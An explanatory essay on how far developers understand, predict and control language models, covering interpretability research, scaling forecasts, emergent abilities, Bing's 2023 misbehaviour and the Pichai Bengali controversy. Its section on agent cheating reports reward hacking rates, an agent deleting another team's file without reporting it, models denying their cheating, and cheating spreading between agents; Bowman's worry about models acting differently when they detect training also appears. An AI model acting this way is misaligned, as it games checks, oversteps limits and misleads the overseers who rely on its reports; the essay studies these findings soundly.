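The 2023 studies produced lists of parts. In March 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how such parts worked together on particular prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. Anthropic's researchers replaced some of the network's neurons with features, recorded which features influenced which others as the model answered a prompt, and drew the result as a diagram. They then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as the diagram predicted.

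One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. So the model had worked out the state first and hadn't just memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

Another prompt was the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man grabbing a carrot. Features for "rabbit" were active before Claude started the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When researchers suppressed those features, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. Claude was choosing the rhyme first and then writing a line to reach it. This finding answers the same sort of question as how GPT-4 handled the awkward letters in its alphabetical Cinderella, though it doesn't show what GPT-4 did.

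The researchers also looked at how Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude gave a plausible but wrong explanation, saying that it had carried the one, as children learn to do in school.

Anthropic's method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even then it captured only part of the calculation, and analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. The successes are real mechanistic explanations, since the researchers tested them by intervening in the model, but they cover very few prompts, all of them short and picked by the researchers.

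Amodei wrote about this a month later in an essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an introduction to Anthropic's 2025 work, reproduces a passage in which he says that outsiders are right to be alarmed that developers don't understand their own creations, and that "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He also thought recent progress was large, and Anthropic aimed to be able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. His admission needs to be read with some care. As the head of a company that sells language models, he had reason to play down how little he understood them, but he also had reason to emphasize it, because interpretability was one of the company's main research bets and greater ignorance strengthened the case for it. Still, his company had just published the most detailed explanations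 of a commercial model, and he didn't think they were enough to show that developers understood their models.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found activity in its brain. They did it to show how statistical false alarms can arise in brain scans. Researchers divide a scan into many thousands of small blocks and test each for activity. If one test in a thousand gives a false alarm, about 100 out of 100,000 blocks will look active by chance, even in a dead fish.

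Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), think that research on neural networks has the same problem. They cite several results in which standard methods, including the kind Anthropic used to find features, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Those networks were untrained, so they contained no learned procedure to explain. What the methods found came from the methods themselves or from patterns in the input text.

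This is a serious problem for any study that judges an explanation by how sensible it looks. A person who rates a feature as "legal language" confirms that the feature fires on legal language, but a random mixture of activations may sometimes do something similar. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report how uncertain it is, and compare it with rival explanations of the same network. At the very least, a method should do better on a trained network than on a random one.

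Experiments that change the network are harder to dismiss. The model is unlikely to answer Sacramento by chance just when the researchers put in California. But Méloux and colleagues include such causal methods among those that can mislead, because several different explanations may predict the same change. The explanation of the modular-addition network is better supported than those of Claude because it gives exact numbers for every possible sum, and a false explanation would be very unlikely to get them all right.

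### Cammarata's claim that networks are already legible

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had proposed OpenAI's neuron study, wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he had been too pessimistic. He argues that most single neurons have functions that people can understand, and that much of the field, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

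Cammarata began with the image-recognition network that contained the famous cat-and-car neuron. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based on an MIT Technology Review article, he concluded that the neuron was responding to a V shape shared by cats' faces and cars. The network's last layer had the fewest easily interpreted neurons, almost none. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same pictures, but with design improvements that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

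He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a good test of superposition. If networks mix unrelated things because they run out of neurons, small networks should mix more. Cammarata found that they didn't. In a small network, one neuron responded to cars of every kind, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

He thinks that a neuron in a language model often comes to respond to seemingly unrelated things because the range of what it detects expands. One neuron started out detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. To someone who sees only the finished neuron, the letters and the phrase look unrelated. In other cases, the confusion came from the tools used to study neurons. One neuron responded to the Titanic and also to seemingly unrelated text, but in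 many of those cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the words before.

Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. Activations in this model can be negative as well as positive, and he counts the two directions of each neuron separately, as "poles". About 90 percent of the poles had one main job, some 7 percent had two related jobs, and he didn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. For comparison, he puts the share of interpretable neurons in OpenAI's 2023 study at 1.7 percent, using the most generous measure from that project. (The stricter count of scores above 0.8 comes to about 0.3 percent.)

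The difference between 1.7 and 90 percent doesn't measure a rise in understanding, because the two studies looked at different models, used different tools, and had different standards for what counts as one job. Cammarata says his figure depends on how weak activations are treated and on whether related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two.

In November, his colleagues gave a more formal account in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a newer Qwen model that divides its neurons into groups, called experts, and uses only some of the groups for each word. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent, so its predictions depend mostly on the few neurons that fire strongly. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. A second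 model used the descriptions to distinguish passages in which a neuron fires from random text, and was right 95 percent of the time.

The 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because random text makes an easy comparison. If a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado, the description "American places" would often be good enough. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations that a model had simulated from the description. When the neuron was firing strongly, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. They also had agents write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion words and word fragments, which would be hard to do from a vague description. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

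Some researchers outside Goodfire have reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons described a model's calculations as compactly as learned features did, without the need to train a second network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire, to address the weakness that OpenAI had pointed out in 2023. In Meta's Llama 3.1, they found a neuron that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose researchers had given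 up on single neurons in their 2023 study.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees about the neurons but thinks the crowding happens in the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. The layers communicate through this list, and Linsefors expects it to hold more concepts than it has room for. In that case, researchers could label the neurons and still have trouble following what passes between them.

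A stronger objection came from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each word to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons to about 286,000. The paper also points out that Goodfire had left out one expert that is always switched on. Including it raises the share of active neurons that Goodfire's model keeps from about 8 percent to about 18 percent. These results don't test the claim that 90 percent of neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. They do suggest that a large model with tidy neurons could be harder to follow than a small one with messy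 neurons, because many more neurons take part in every word.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) criticizes the choice of texts used to test the method. It argues that people want to explain language models mainly because the models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations, and it calls for testing the method on gibberish, on prompts written to break a model's rules, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should tell a researcher more about what the model will do than reading the prompt alone would.

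*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also includes reactions from three established researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but said it didn't change the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

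Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because Cammarata is counting the neurons that somebody can label, while Hilton is estimating how much of the whole calculation anybody can explain. A researcher could label every neuron in a model correctly and still not know how tens of thousands of them combine to tell Cinderella in alphabetical order. Cammarata concedes that how much the combinations matter is an open question. If his figures hold up, they do more than anything else since 2023 to weaken the letter's claim that no one "can" understand these models, because they would mean that the parts of a large network are mostly open to study. They would still not explain how those parts produce an answer.

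### Is next-word prediction already an explanation?

Some people say that a language model predicts the next word because its developers trained it to, and that nothing more about how it works is left to explain.

Researchers can predict some of a language model's behavior from how it was trained. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 percent of the time when it was an unlikely one, though the cipher is equally easy in both cases. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this kind of mistake from the fact that the model was trained to produce probable text, without examining its weights.

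But "it predicts the next word" describes the task, and networks can do the same task in different ways, as the clock and pizza methods of modular addition show. GPT-2 and GPT-4 both predict the next word, so the phrase can't explain why only GPT-4 can write the Cinderella story. The phrase can also mislead. In the rhyming couplet, Claude had selected "rabbit" before it began the line, though most people who hear that a model produces one word at a time would guess that it doesn't plan ahead.

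The phrase is also not quite accurate for a finished product, because human feedback doesn't always reward the most likely continuation of the text. So the objection explains some broad tendencies in what models do, but not the procedure or the reason for any one answer, which are the two things developers say they don't know.

### Drugs and brains

A different objection is that even if the creators don't understand their models, it's unclear why that should matter. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it reduces pain until the pharmacologist John Vane found out in 1971. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how they make people unconscious. Employers also hire people even though nobody can read their neurons.

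This counts against Amodei's claim that the ignorance is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", but it doesn't contradict the letter's sentence, which would be just as true if the ignorance were harmless. Amodei might reply that chemists discovered ether rather than designed it, while companies build language models from nothing. But the companies don't design the weights either, which are the part they can't explain.

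The examples also suggest that people can sometimes reasonably use what they don't understand. When researchers don't know how a drug works, they can still test it on patients and count what happens. Such trials work because the drug stays the same and has a narrow purpose. A painkiller contains the same molecule ten years after its trial, and people still take it for pain. Companies, however, replace their language models every few months, and people use them for almost anything, so a test of one model on one set of tasks is less useful for predicting results for later models or other tasks.

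The comparison with brains is weaker, because people judging one another have the same kind of brain and a lifetime of experience with other people. When a colleague explains how she added two numbers, her account is probably about right, but Claude's account of its own addition was false even though it sounded just as human.

Anthropic also made the comparison with brains, but drew a more hopeful lesson. Neuroscientists have learned enough to treat some diseases, such as epilepsy, though much about the brain remains mysterious. Researchers who study networks have an easier job because they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and rerun the same input as often as they like. No one can do that with a living brain, and in 2023 only people with access to OpenAI's weights could do it with GPT-4.

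## What "predict" and "reliably control" meant

About a week before the letter, OpenAI published a successful forecast of GPT-4's average error at the end of training. Its researchers had based the forecast on much smaller models, though they couldn't explain how the weights of any of these models worked. Meteorologists, by contrast, know the physics of the atmosphere well but can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next month, because small errors in today's measurements grow too fast. So even a full explanation of GPT-4's weights might have left its behaviour hard to predict.

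In 2023, developers could predict a model's average error very closely, but they had mixed success predicting its test scores. They had no good way to predict what it would do in a situation nobody had tested.

### Forecasting GPT-4 from smaller models

Researchers call the average error the loss. The error for each word of a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word before seeing it. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and lower probabilities give higher losses. The toy network that had to continue "happy" first gave "birthday" a probability of 27 percent, a loss of 1.31. After one correction, it gave 33 percent, a loss of 1.11.

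A model's loss falls in a regular way as its developer spends more computation on training. OpenAI used this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the amount of computation and L(C) is the final loss. Researchers choose a, b and c to fit the models they have already trained. Because b is negative, aC^b shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, since even a perfect model can't always predict the next word.

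Here is how a forecast works, with invented numbers. Three small models use a hundred-millionth, a millionth and a ten-thousandth of the big model's computation, and their losses are 2.6, 1.8 and 1.4. The first hundredfold increase in computation lowered the loss by 0.8 and the next by 0.4, half as much. Two more hundredfold increases lead to the big model. If the pattern holds, they will lower the loss by 0.2 and 0.1, so the forecast is 1.1. (In the formula, a is about 0.1, b about −0.15 and c is 1.)

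OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss using models that had each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The company made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The forecast was highly accurate.

You can't tell from a loss of 1.1 whether a model can write a working program, so OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. This time the smaller models had used up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The researchers sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered their predictions before training ended. They published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did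 worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

But OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems. Its method extrapolates from how often smaller models succeed, so it doesn't work on problems they never solve. OpenAI had therefore shown that it could predict how much better GPT-4 would be at tasks smaller models sometimes managed, but not when a model would start to do something that all the smaller ones failed at.

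OpenAI's report also includes a trend that reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks at which larger models do worse. One of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, describes a bet and its outcome and asks whether the person was right to take it. Suppose a woman has a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $20, and she plays and wins. The bet loses $88 on average, so she was wrong to take it. Larger models had been more likely than smaller ones to judge by the outcome. Anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse, but it did much better. OpenAI cited the result as a sign that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

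### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had described this mixture of predictable and unpredictable results a year earlier, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They likened a model's general performance to a seasonal average and its individual skills to the weather on a single day. One of their examples was three-digit addition in GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in several sizes. The loss fell smoothly as the models grew, but accuracy at addition rose abruptly. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

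*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of these abilities. One involved a test called Word in Context, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and OpenAI's researchers wrongly suspected that the model's design or its training objective was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design with about three times as many parameters, and it beat chance.

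When the Future of Life Institute wrote about "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", it was repeating what researchers at the leading companies had published.

### Schaeffer's reply

About a month after the letter, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Take sums with five-digit answers, and suppose a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p × p × p × p × p, and on average it gets 5 × (1 − p) digits wrong. Four models of increasing size might then score as follows:

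| Model | Chance of getting one digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| B | 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| C | 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| D | 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong digits falls by exactly 1 from each model to the next. If only fully correct answers count, A and B look unable to add, and the ability seems to appear between B and D. A would most likely score zero on a test of 50 sums, even though it has a slight ability to add.

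The same arithmetic makes Ganguli's figures look less dramatic. If the answers had three digits, scores of 8 and 80 percent would correspond to getting 43 and 93 percent of individual digits right. That is a big improvement, but 43 percent is already well above guessing.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digits in real sums aren't independent, but their experiments with GPT-3 models came out much as the simple formula predicts. When they counted errors instead of perfect answers, the jumps disappeared. When they added more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in the BIG-bench tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing ways of scoring. By choosing a strict enough scoring method, they created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. In an article by Stanford's institute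 for human-centred AI, Schaeffer suggested that the letter's worry about emergent capabilities could perhaps be set aside.

That goes too far, for a reason Wei and colleagues had already given. On six BIG-bench tasks, they had found that smaller models assigned steadily more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance, but this didn't tell them how large a model had to be before its score would rise. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), adds that people usually care about the all-or-nothing score. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run at all. The paper also suggests that hindsight may play a part, since researchers tend to find the smooth measure only after seeing the jump.

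Schaeffer later helped explain why multiple-choice scores are so hard to forecast. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models* (2024), a researcher has to predict how the model will divide its probability among the wrong options, as well as how much it will give the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40 percent. It answers correctly if the other three options get 20 percent each, but wrongly if one of them gets 45 percent.

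Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large exams with gradual measures, including one that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. Performance still stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. Another kind of jump can appear when researchers train the same model several times from different random weights. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the runs can split into two groups, one that acquires a skill and one that doesn't. The average over many runs may then rise smoothly with size, but this average is little help to a company that trains its largest model only once.

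By November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) had concluded that the choice of metric explains some emergent abilities but not all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues weakened the letter's account of skills appearing without warning, but they didn't give developers a way to know, before training a larger model, which new skills it would have.

### The trend in task length

Forecasters have since found a more useful measure than loss to extrapolate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing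 roughly tenfold per year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

The doubling time seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make each one 2.3 times longer or shorter.

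Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, knew the trend but was still surprised in early 2026. In January she forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The record then was about five hours. By March a new model had reached roughly 12, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too low. METR's November figure is close to her forecast, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is loose.

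The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A manager who knows METR's trend can therefore expect next year's models to do much longer software tasks, but can't tell from it whether they will be able to do a particular job in the office.

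### Bing and the limits of testing

The remaining difficulty is that people can type anything into a language model. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that even its creators may not know about most of its abilities until somebody asks for them. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to make it talk about any subject they liked. GPT-3 also solved hard problems better when asked to write out its reasoning, which researchers discovered only months after OpenAI released the model.

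That second example comes from *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023). Samuel Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic, set out in April 2023 to summarise views that he thought were fairly common among the researchers building these models. Four of his eight points match the letter's verbs. On "understand", he wrote that experts couldn't yet interpret the inner workings of language models. On "predict", he was more precise than the institute. He wrote that models become more capable in a predictable way as companies spend more on them, but particular behaviours appear unpredictably, so a company that trains a bigger model is "buying a mystery box". On "reliably control", he wrote that there were no reliable techniques for steering a model's behaviour.

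To control models, developers could word the prompt carefully, train the model further on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bowman thought that these techniques worked well enough to make useful products, and often worked better on larger models, which pick up human concepts more easily. But none of them could guarantee that a model would behave properly in every situation. He also thought larger models could be harder to control in one way, because they are better at detecting when they are in training and might learn to behave as expected there and differently elsewhere.

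Microsoft had run into the problem two months earlier. On 7 February 2023 it opened its Bing chatbot, which used an early version of GPT-4, to a limited group of users. During a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It threatened other users. Bowman notes that Microsoft had tested the system extensively before launch, and the company plainly hadn't wanted any of this. He thought the weaknesses he described had probably played some part, but he was judging from outside Microsoft, and the episode doesn't show which part of the training failed.

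Microsoft had no quick way to retrain the model so that it would never do this again. On 17 February the company limited conversations to five exchanges, because the chatbot had mostly misbehaved in long ones.

### Bender's answer

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought the letter's claim about control was wrong. The institute had listed one of her papers first in the letter's first footnote, but she was one of the letter's sharpest critics. She answered that the creators of ChatGPT could reliably control it by not offering it to the public as an easy source of unreliable text.

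Bender and the institute mean different things by "control". For Bender, a company controls a system if it can decide whether anybody gets to use it. The institute meant that a developer should be able to make a running model behave as intended. Both claims can be true, because Microsoft had Bender's kind of control over Bing, and used it when it shortened the conversations, but could not make Bing behave as intended.

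The institute's own proposal also depended on Bender's kind of control, because labs can pause training only if they are able to stop. It complained that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" in which no company wanted to stop alone. Bender's answer is a reminder that companies choose to release their models, and that they can't excuse the results by pointing out that the models are hard to steer.

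Still, companies can lose this control. In early March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA, and Meta could not recall the copies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes release as one of the best ways to discover a model's new abilities, so a company that keeps its model private, as Bender advises, will know less about what it has built.

### How often agents cheat

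By 2026 companies were using language models as agents, which run commands and change files by themselves, so a lapse in control could do more harm than an upsetting conversation. One common lapse is reward hacking, where an agent cheats to complete its task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

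In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its researchers ran each model through 25 scenarios several times and calculated the share of runs in which it cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. The highest reported rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

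A difference that large suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating, which counts against reading the letter as a claim that control is hopeless. But "reliably" sets a higher standard, and at a rate of 0.8 percent, a million such tasks would still include about 8,000 cases of cheating.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that five leading models all cheated on a set of hacking tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most didn't admit it afterwards. In the same month, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) described how the security company Dreadnode tried to stop cheating by forbidding it. Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks with three versions of the instructions. The strictest version listed the forbidden methods and warned that any cheating would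 mean automatic failure. It lowered the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more after a warning than without one.

Agents that work in groups are harder still to predict. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. If the record showed that the teammate's work had been accepted, 94 percent of them cheated. Most copied the trick even when the record showed that it had been rejected. Some of the agents then moved on to a new problem with no teammates' work to look at. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. A developer who tested these agents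 only one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they cheat.

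## What company leaders and the press said in 2023

The Future of Life Institute doesn't build language models, so its claim about their creators was about other people's knowledge. Several of those creators spoke publicly in 2023 about what they didn't understand. Most made narrower claims than the institute's letter did, and reporters often broadened them.

### What the developers said

Bills and colleagues made the bluntest statement in a paper on GPT-2's neurons, which OpenAI published on 9 May. They opened it by writing that language models had become more capable and more widely used, "but we do not understand how they work". In OpenAI's announcement the same day, they wrote only that "our understanding of how they work internally is still very limited". The announcement is more accurate, because OpenAI did understand the arithmetic of its models and how it trained them. The technology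 site SiliconANGLE quoted the softer version in *OpenAI is using GPT-4 to explain the behavior of large language models* (2023).

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, was more guarded. On Lex Fridman's podcast in late March, he said OpenAI didn't always know why its model did one thing rather than another. He compared this ignorance to a "fog of war" that the company was pushing back, and said making GPT-4 had taken a lot of understanding.

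Altman's best-known line from his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May was that if this technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Asked about jobs, he called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and said that people had a great deal of control over how they used it. Altman did not claim in either remark that nobody understands GPT-4. The second sounds almost like the opposite, but he was talking about users' choice of what to do with the model, not developers' ability to control what it does.

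Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July, at the hearing where Russell said that nobody knew the internal principles of many current systems. His most widely reported warning was that AI might help people make biological weapons within two or three years. He also said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that a company couldn't easily find all the bad behaviour a model was capable of before releasing it widely. This point is closer to the letter's claim about being unable to "predict" AI systems than to its claim about being unable to "understand" them. Two weeks later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why networks become more intelligent when they get more data and computation, and Amodei answered that we still don't know. He was talking about why training works so well, which is a separate question from what a trained model is doing.

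Speaking about particular answers, Google CEO Sundar Pichai told CBS in April that you "can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got wrong".

| Statement | What was unknown | Who didn't know it | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's letter, March | How the systems work, what they will do and how to control them | "No one", including the creators | Only "reliably", which applies to control |
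| Altman on a podcast, March | Why a model does one thing and not another | OpenAI | Not always, and improving |
| Pichai on CBS, April | Why a model gave an answer or got it wrong | "You", meaning anyone in the field | "Fully", "quite", "some ideas", and improving |
| Bills and colleagues, paper, May | How language models work | "We" | None |
| Bills and colleagues, announcement, May | How they work internally | "Our understanding" | Limited, but not absent |
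| Amodei on a podcast, August | Why more data and computation make a network more capable | "We" | "Still" |

Like Anthropic that October, these developers were describing what they hadn't worked out yet, not what is impossible to understand. Altman and Pichai both said they were making progress. None of them was complaining about secrecy, since they ran the companies that kept the information secret.

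### The *60 Minutes* broadcast

CBS aired Pichai's interview on its news programme *60 Minutes* on 16 April. Google had launched its chatbot, Bard, a month earlier, after Microsoft added one to its search engine. *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) described the interview as part of a publicity campaign by a worried company that usually avoided the press.

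The passage that caused the controversy lasts a little over a minute. According to CBS News' transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, it begins with a voiceover by the correspondent, Scott Pelley. He said that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills nobody had expected, and that how this happens is "not well understood". As an example, he said a Google program had adapted on its own after somebody prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". On screen, a user asked the program questions in Bengali and got answers in Bengali and English.

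James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said the company had discovered that, after very little prompting in Bengali, the program "can now translate all of Bengali". Google had therefore started a research project that aimed to cover a thousand languages.

Pichai then said that everyone in the field calls "an aspect of this" a black box. He said that you don't fully understand it and can't quite tell why it gave an answer or got one wrong. "We have some ideas," he said, "and our ability to understand this gets better over time." Pelley asked why he had turned it loose on society if he didn't fully understand how it worked. Pichai replied that he didn't think people fully understood the human mind either.

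It was Pelley, in the voiceover, who said that a model had learned Bengali without training, not Pichai. A second transcript, Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, also gives that sentence to the narrator. But CBS put Pichai's remark straight after the Bengali example and left out whatever question he had been answering, so most viewers would have thought that "this" meant the Bengali. His words better fit the more ordinary question of why a chatbot gives a particular answer, which would be just as hard to explain if the chatbot were answering in English.

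The wording first changed during the interview. Pichai had spoken of an aspect that people didn't fully understand, and Pelley restated this as not fully understanding how "it" works. If Pichai's "Yeah" was agreement, he accepted a broader claim than his own. But he may only have been starting his sentence, and Rev's transcript omits the word.

Pelley had asked why a company would release a system it doesn't understand. Pichai's comparison with the human mind didn't answer him, because a human mind isn't something a company releases. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* reported that Bender called the comparison a "rhetorical sleight of hand".

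### Where the Bengali came from

CBS confirmed to The Daily Beast after the broadcast that the AI program was PaLM, not Bard. PaLM is a language model with 540 billion parameters, and Google later used its technology in Bard.

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, looked into the claim the next day and wrote on Twitter that it "appears to be a lie" (Mitchell, 2023). She had helped lead Google's AI ethics team before Google fired her in 2021, which may have biased her against the company, but her evidence came from Google's own paper on PaLM, published a year earlier. According to BuzzFeed News, the paper reported that Bengali made up 0.026 percent of the training data.

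Bengali made up about one part in 3,800 of PaLM's enormous training set. The Daily Beast puts the amount at roughly 194 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a Bengali word takes three tokens on average, that is about 65 million words, or the length of 650 novels of 100,000 words each.

Mitchell explained the demonstration by saying that a model trained on Bengali will draw on that training when prompted in Bengali. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a few questions could only bring out what PaLM had learned in training, not teach it a whole language.

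Google didn't dispute that PaLM's training data included Bengali. Its spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed otherwise. PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but nobody had trained it to translate, answer questions, or do both at once. Post said that it "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". The transcript supports his first point, since it was Pelley who said that PaLM hadn't been trained on Bengali. But Manyika followed that false statement with "We discovered", and neither he nor Pichai corrected it in the broadcast.

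Pichai must have known that PaLM had read some Bengali. He had demonstrated the same ability in his speech at Google's developer conference in May 2022 (Pichai, 2022). PaLM received two sample questions in Bengali, with answers in Bengali and English, and then had to name the national song of Bangladesh. It answered correctly, which Pichai called "not that surprising because you would expect that content to exist in Bengali". He was more impressed that PaLM could list popular pizza toppings in New York, which people seldom discuss in Bengali. The speech counts against Mitchell's suspicion that Google's executives "literally don't understand how it works", at least as an explanation of the false claim about Bengali.

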